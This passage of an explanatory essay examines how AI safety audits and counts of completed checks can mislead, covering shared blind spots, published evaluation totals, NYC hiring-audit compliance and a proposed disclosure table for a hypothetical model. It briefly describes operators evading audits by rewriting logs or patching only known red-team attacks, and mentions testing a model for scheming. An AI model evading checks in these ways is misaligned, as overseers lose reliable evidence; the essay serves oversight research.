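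The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because strength in one area does not prevent failure in another. A company could get an undeserved pass by controlling the auditor, sharing a blind spot with it, or altering the records. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for control, but if it uses the audited company's own model to read the agent's account of itself, the whole audit gets a 0. A company that will not disclose its technology can get at most a 1 on the question of shared blind spots.

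This weakest-link rule works best against someone who is trying to cheat, who will look for the weakest point. It can rank audits badly when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. In the researchers' calculations, an internal team with separate technology and tamper-evident records finds and reports at least 52% of missed faults of every type. An audit with a 2 on all three questions finds and reports only 46% for some types, yet it gets the higher overall grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

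Those percentages are not measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs to their model, and nobody has yet measured them for real audits:

- **Miss rate.** They assume that an agent or an AI auditor misses 10% of faults.
- **Shared misses.** They assume that common causes account for 90%, 70%, 46% and 5% of an auditor's misses at technology grades 0, 1, 2 and 3. They derived the 46% from Kohli's judges and took the 5% from a standard for safety electronics.
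- **Reporting.** They assume that auditors at control grades 1, 2 and 3 report 60%, 90% and 100% of the faults they find.

The paper considers a company that checks one agent with another from the same model family and has an internal team report the results. With the paper's inputs for this case, the second agent's work reveals only 5.9% of the faults that the first one missed, even among the types of fault that leave a trace in the logs. Other plausible inputs give 2.0% to 15.7%, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as detection rates for any real system. They have a stronger argument that an auditor who relies entirely on logs cannot discover that the operator has rewritten them if the rewriting leaves no trace.

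The grades do not cover shared benchmarks or a shared list of risks. An audit could get a 3 on every question and still look for the wrong things, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call "well-attested irrelevance".

### A second line of argument

A developer might try to avoid shared blind spots by adding a completely different argument for the same claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analysed this strategy for a safety system that is supposed to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument was that the system had passed 4,602 tests without a failure. The other was a formal verification that the software matched its specification.

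Tests and verification are very different kinds of evidence, but the same mistake can undermine both. Tests are only as good as the method for deciding whether each output was correct, and verification only as good as the specification. Someone who misunderstood what the system was supposed to do could get both the method and the specification wrong.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, verification alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and tests alone leave 7.4%. Multiplying the two, as if they were independent, would give 0.9%. The doubt after both is 6.2%, because a faulty specification makes a faulty method of judging the tests more likely. In a more encouraging example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt, and both together leave 4.5%. However, the probabilities printed for that example optimistically assume that the two faults are less likely to occur together than they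 would be by chance.

A successful check can even reduce confidence in a claim. In another example, the tests alone give 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7%. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that any system would pass verification against a faulty specification, so the successful verification raised the probability that the specification was faulty from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification was faulty, the method of judging the tests probably was too, so the test results became weaker evidence.

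They found this example by searching for extreme numbers and took no position on whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. But the reasoning could apply to Heron. If Heron gets a perfect score on a test where even good models usually lose a few points, the hospital might reasonably suspect that the grader marks everything as harmless. The hospital should then have less confidence in any earlier evaluation that used the same grader.

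### What a different check adds

Overlapping checks still add information, and different ones can add a lot. Knight and Leveson said that their result did not mean the voting method should never be used. In the repetition with AI agents, a single program failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed an average of 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' average would have been below one. Even with the shared mistakes, voting prevented about two-thirds of the failures.

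Variety seems to help as well. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

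After Heron passes five checks with the shared blind spot, the probability that it is sound is 95.2%. A sixth check of the same kind would not change that. Suppose the developer instead commissions a poor check that misses 60% of flaws but does not share the blind spot. The chance that all six checks miss a flaw is then 12% (20% × 60%), and a pass raises the probability that Heron is sound to 97.1%. If the new check misses only 30% of flaws, these figures become 6% and 98.5%.

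The new check has to differ from the existing ones in a way that could reveal what they miss. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures. Similarly, rewording Heron's English test requests would not reveal a flaw that appears only in Swahili, but a few hundred requests in Swahili might. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that a safety case state which assumptions its pieces of evidence share, to make shared weaknesses easier to spot.

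Heron's developer could also measure the overlap by running all five checks on the same 20 planted flaws. If the checks were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 escaped all five would be about 5%. With the shared cause, about four would escape. This method is practical when shared misses are fairly common. But for software that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence.

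Planting flaws also cannot reveal a risk that is missing from a shared list, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of. The developer is more likely to find a missing risk by asking people who have never seen the list, such as the hospital's doctors, to write their own.

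## What counts of completed checks leave out

A large number of checks may be worth little if they overlap. The total also leaves out what each check looked for, how many models failed, and whether anyone acted on the results. Governments and companies publish such totals, and sometimes little else about their checks.

### Four published totals

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has tested over 30 models since November 2023. That total, which dates from December 2025, includes every model tested, whatever the result. All of them were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Someone who saw only the total could easily assume that a government had found over 30 models safe.

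CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, counts evaluations instead of models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One model may account for several evaluations. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards instead of the version the public uses. The announcement gives no pass mark or number of failures.

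The two totals look similar but should not be compared, because the American centre is probably counting smaller checks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. If budgets like these paid for both totals, and the checks were the same size, the American centre would be about ten times as productive as the British institute.

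By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services in China had completed national registration, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The test for national registration allows up to 10% of a service's answers to be unacceptable. The 955 applications directly use models that were already registered, so adding the two figures to get 2,200 would count some models many times.

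There seems to be no official count of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a certified company's own page, says the standard covers an organisation's "management system", meaning its arrangements for developing and using AI responsibly. A certificate is not an assessment of any particular model, and one certificate could cover a company with fifty models. ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates, so it asks accredited certifiers how many valid ones they have (ISO, 2017). GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists the results for 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. If a certifier advertises a worldwide total for 2024, readers therefore cannot check it against ISO's survey.

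### Failures, gaps and expired results

China's 1,245 registrations are all passes, and the announcement does not say how many applications officials refused. Suppose that 20% of the services companies submit are flawed. The refusal formula from the discussion of approvals then gives very different limits on what a registration could be worth, depending on the missing number:

| Applications | Refused | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability that a registered service is sound |
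|---|---|---|---|
| 1,245 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 1,260 | 15 | 1.06 | 81% |
| 1,400 | 155 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1,500 | 255 | 6.7 | 96% |

The total also leaves out products that nobody checked. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) notes that by July 2026, a Chinese government campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The registry held at most 2,200 services and applications at the time. Unless the two counts define a product differently, most of those products must have been unregistered, though some may not have needed to register.

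Whole categories of risk can go unchecked in the same way. The American centre's evaluations focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's new name. The centre could complete many of these evaluations without testing whether a model flatters its users.

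A developer's list of evaluations may include few by outsiders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about two outside evaluations per card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, so if one of them overlooks a risk, several companies' cards could omit it. Some of these organisations also receive money from the developers they help to evaluate.

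Some results never reach the public. The British institute said in 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. When the centre stopped, and how completely, is unclear because NIST lists an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. In either country, the number of evaluations can rise without the public learning anything new about any model.

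Results also go out of date, but the total number of completed checks seldom falls. An organisation that completes one check a month for three years can advertise 36 checks, but if each is good evidence for six months, only six are still current. In September and October 2026, Chinese officials recorded a change to the registration details of just one service. Developers had presumably updated many more of the thousand or so models already registered, so the registry probably does not keep up with the versions people use.

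### Findings without a public response

Finding a flaw does the public little good if nobody fixes it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of fixes. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

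Most of the findings did not report a hazard. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

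The 86% is the share of significant findings that the company did not publicly link to a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A finding would be in the 86% even if the company had quietly retrained its model in response, or had announced a new filter without mentioning who prompted it. Companies do sometimes fix flaws privately, as in the government tests that Brundage and colleagues cite. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings in the 86%, they would have dealt with 57% of all significant findings. If they had privately fixed none, the figure would be 14%.

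An outsider has no way to choose between those figures, and this is the study's most important result. Someone deciding whether to use Heron needs to know whether a published flaw is still there, and for most significant findings the public record does not show this. Governments made some documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, more than one might expect, but only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up.

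### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, is the best test so far of what people can learn from a public count of AI audits. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test each tool every year for differences by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

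The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply, so the number of completed audits wouldn't show that the tools are fair even if every employer obeyed the law.

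*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The roughly 95% without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Two companies can use the same tool and have different duties, because the law covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the employer's decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

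Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, because they don't know which employers needed one. For the same reason, the count of 18 cannot be converted into a compliance rate.

The published audits may also have been unusually favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that line. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These employers may have feared that a bad result would help someone sue them for discrimination, and may have feared that more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

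A larger collection gives a less one-sided picture. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers therefore did publish some bad results. But the researchers also found audits that should hardly have counted as checks:

- **Invented data.** The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Such an audit would give the same result for a fair tool and a biased one.
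- **Repeated results.** Reports from four employers that used the same company's tools probably included results from the same analysis. The law allows employers to pool their data, but a reader who counted four separate audits would be counting some evidence more than once.
- **Missing applicants.** In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants.
- **Missing years.** Of 25 audit reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some organisations posted the new audit over the old one, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

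Applicants whose race or sex is not recorded can substantially change an audit's result. Suppose that, in the example above, the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio is 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

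The city's own complaint figures were no more informative. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcing the law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city would therefore have received few complaints whether or not employers obeyed the law.

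The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real and included the one the department noticed, the department caught about 6% of them. Its low count was evidence of a weak review, though a report of "32 audits reviewed, one problem found" would have sounded like good news about employers. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

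### When a count becomes a target

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a more general version of this problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Auditing had spread rapidly through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, because the system leaves records they can inspect. Organisations then learn to produce those records, and the audit reassures everyone even though the work may be no better than before.

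A company with a certified management system could keep excellent minutes of its AI risk meetings and still release a dangerous model. A certificate can still be informative, because a careless company may find it hard to keep its procedures in order for long. But a count of certificates cannot show how often careless companies fail the audit.

Wright and colleagues, citing the social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart, note that a measurement becomes less reliable the more people use it to make decisions. This is a risk for counts of completed checks, because governments already use such totals to compete and to defend themselves. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government advertises more than 200 registered models, or 30% of China's total. After a state audit of New York City's governance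 of AI, a city spokesperson pointed to the "record number of algorithmic tools documented" in the city's latest annual report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). City agencies report their own tools, so a record number could mean better reporting or more tools.

Suppose a testing organisation has 100 weeks of staff time and ten models to test, two of which are flawed. A quick check takes one week and finds 10% of flaws, while a thorough check takes ten weeks and finds 80%. The organisation could run ten quick checks on each model and report 100 completed checks, or run one thorough check on each and report ten. On average, the thorough checks would find 1.6 of the two flawed models. The quick checks would find 1.3 if they missed flaws independently of one another, but only 0.2 if they all missed the same flaws. A manager whose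 budget depends on the number of checks would still have reason to choose the quick ones.

The manager in this example can truthfully say that each quick check was worth doing and that the organisation completed ten times as many as it might have. The same incentive can lead developers to split one evaluation into several or to repeat a benchmark that their models always pass.

### What a count is good for

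Quick checks look better when there are many models that nobody has examined. If the same organisation faced 100 models, 20 of them flawed, it could give each a quick check and expect to find two flawed models. Ten thorough checks would find 1.6 on average and leave 90 models unchecked. The number of models checked, compared with the number in use, is a good measure of this coverage.

Totals also show how much testing an institute can do. An institute that has tested 30 models has staff, tools and working relationships with developers that a new institute would need years to build. A country that wanted to require testing before every release would need to know how many tests its evaluators can complete in a year.

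Trends can be useful for the same reason. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that China had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. Ten months later it was 1,245. Officials handled 133 new services in September and October 2026. Anyone who knew how many people did this work could estimate how long they spent on each service.

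A trend is informative only if the counting method stays the same. The number of certificates for ISO 9001, a widely used standard on quality management, rose 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. But Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that the 2023 total had fallen by about 428,000 because China's certificates went unreported that year. Much of the increase therefore probably came from certificates that already existed but were not counted in 2023.

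Zero is often the most informative total. If nobody has tested Heron for help with pathogens, passes on other tests can't support the claim about pathogens, and readers should keep their prior belief about it. Gerchick and colleagues found no New York audits that dealt only with promotion, although the law covers promotion as well as hiring. They also knew of no enforcement action by the city. These zeros don't prove that employers broke the law, but they show where an investigator should look, which a large total seldom does as clearly.

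### What to publish beside a total

Suppose Heron's developer puts a banner on its website in December 2026: "12 safety checks completed". All twelve took place. Underneath, the developer could publish a table like this one:

| Safety claim | Checks | Version and date | Detection power | Failures | Open findings | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot gives novices no real help with a pathogen | 2 red-team campaigns | Version 5, October 2026 | 18 of 20 planted flaws | 1, followed by a fix and a pass | None | April 2027, or the next change to the model or filters |
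| The same claim | 5 benchmark runs | Version 4, March 2026 | Not measured | None | None | Expired in June, when version 5 came out |
| The filters run on every public conversation | 1 audit of logs | Version 5, November 2026 | 3 of 10 planted gaps | None | 1: voice conversations not yet examined | May 2027 |
| Heron does not scheme against its developer | 2 outside evaluations | Version 5, September 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | March 2027 |
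| The company follows its procedures for managing AI | 1 certificate | No version, August 2026 | Not measured | None | 2 minor | August 2029 |
| The diagnostic product meets the legal requirements | 1 approval | Version 3, January 2026 | Not measured; the authority refuses 2% of applications | None | None | No date, but hospitals now use version 5 |

Someone worried about pathogens can set aside nine of the twelve checks because they have expired or concern something else. That leaves the two red-team campaigns and the audit of the logs.

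If the red team never breaks a sound model, passing at the first attempt would have meant a 98% chance that Heron is sound on this point, as before. But Heron failed the first campaign, so it was certainly flawed then, and whether it is sound now depends on whether the fix worked. Suppose such fixes work 60% of the time and the second campaign would still catch 90% of the flaws that remained. Passing the second campaign then raises the probability that Heron is sound from 60% to 94%. If the developer had only trained Heron to refuse the attacks from the first campaign, the second would catch fewer of the remaining flaws, and the probability would be closer to 60%. A reader who saw only "2 campaigns completed" would not know to ask how the developer fixed Heron.

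The audit of the logs is weaker evidence, because it found only three of ten planted gaps. If a reader was 70% confident beforehand that the filters run on every conversation, a clean audit would raise that to 77%, but the open finding about voice conversations is a reason to be less confident. Even ignoring that finding, the probability that both claims are true is about 72%, if the doubts about them are independent.

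The table also shows the developer what to do next. If a log audit that caught 90% of planted gaps found nothing wrong with Heron, the reader's confidence would rise from 72% to about 90%. Running the old benchmark again would raise the number on the banner to 13 but wouldn't change the reader's confidence.

A developer could also try to make this table look good, most easily by planting obvious flaws so that every check appears to have high detection power. Someone other than the developer and the tester should choose the flaws, and the developer should publish the number planted as well as the share found. The number matters because finding 18 out of 20 flaws, for example, is compatible with a true detection power anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

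Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a full description of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. The developer could instead publish how many findings are open, how serious each one is and how long it has been open, then add the details after fixing it. The developer could also name the organisation that reported each flaw and ask that organisation to confirm that the fix works. If developers did this routinely, researchers could tell whether a flaw had been fixed privately or neglected, which was not possible in the Belfer study.
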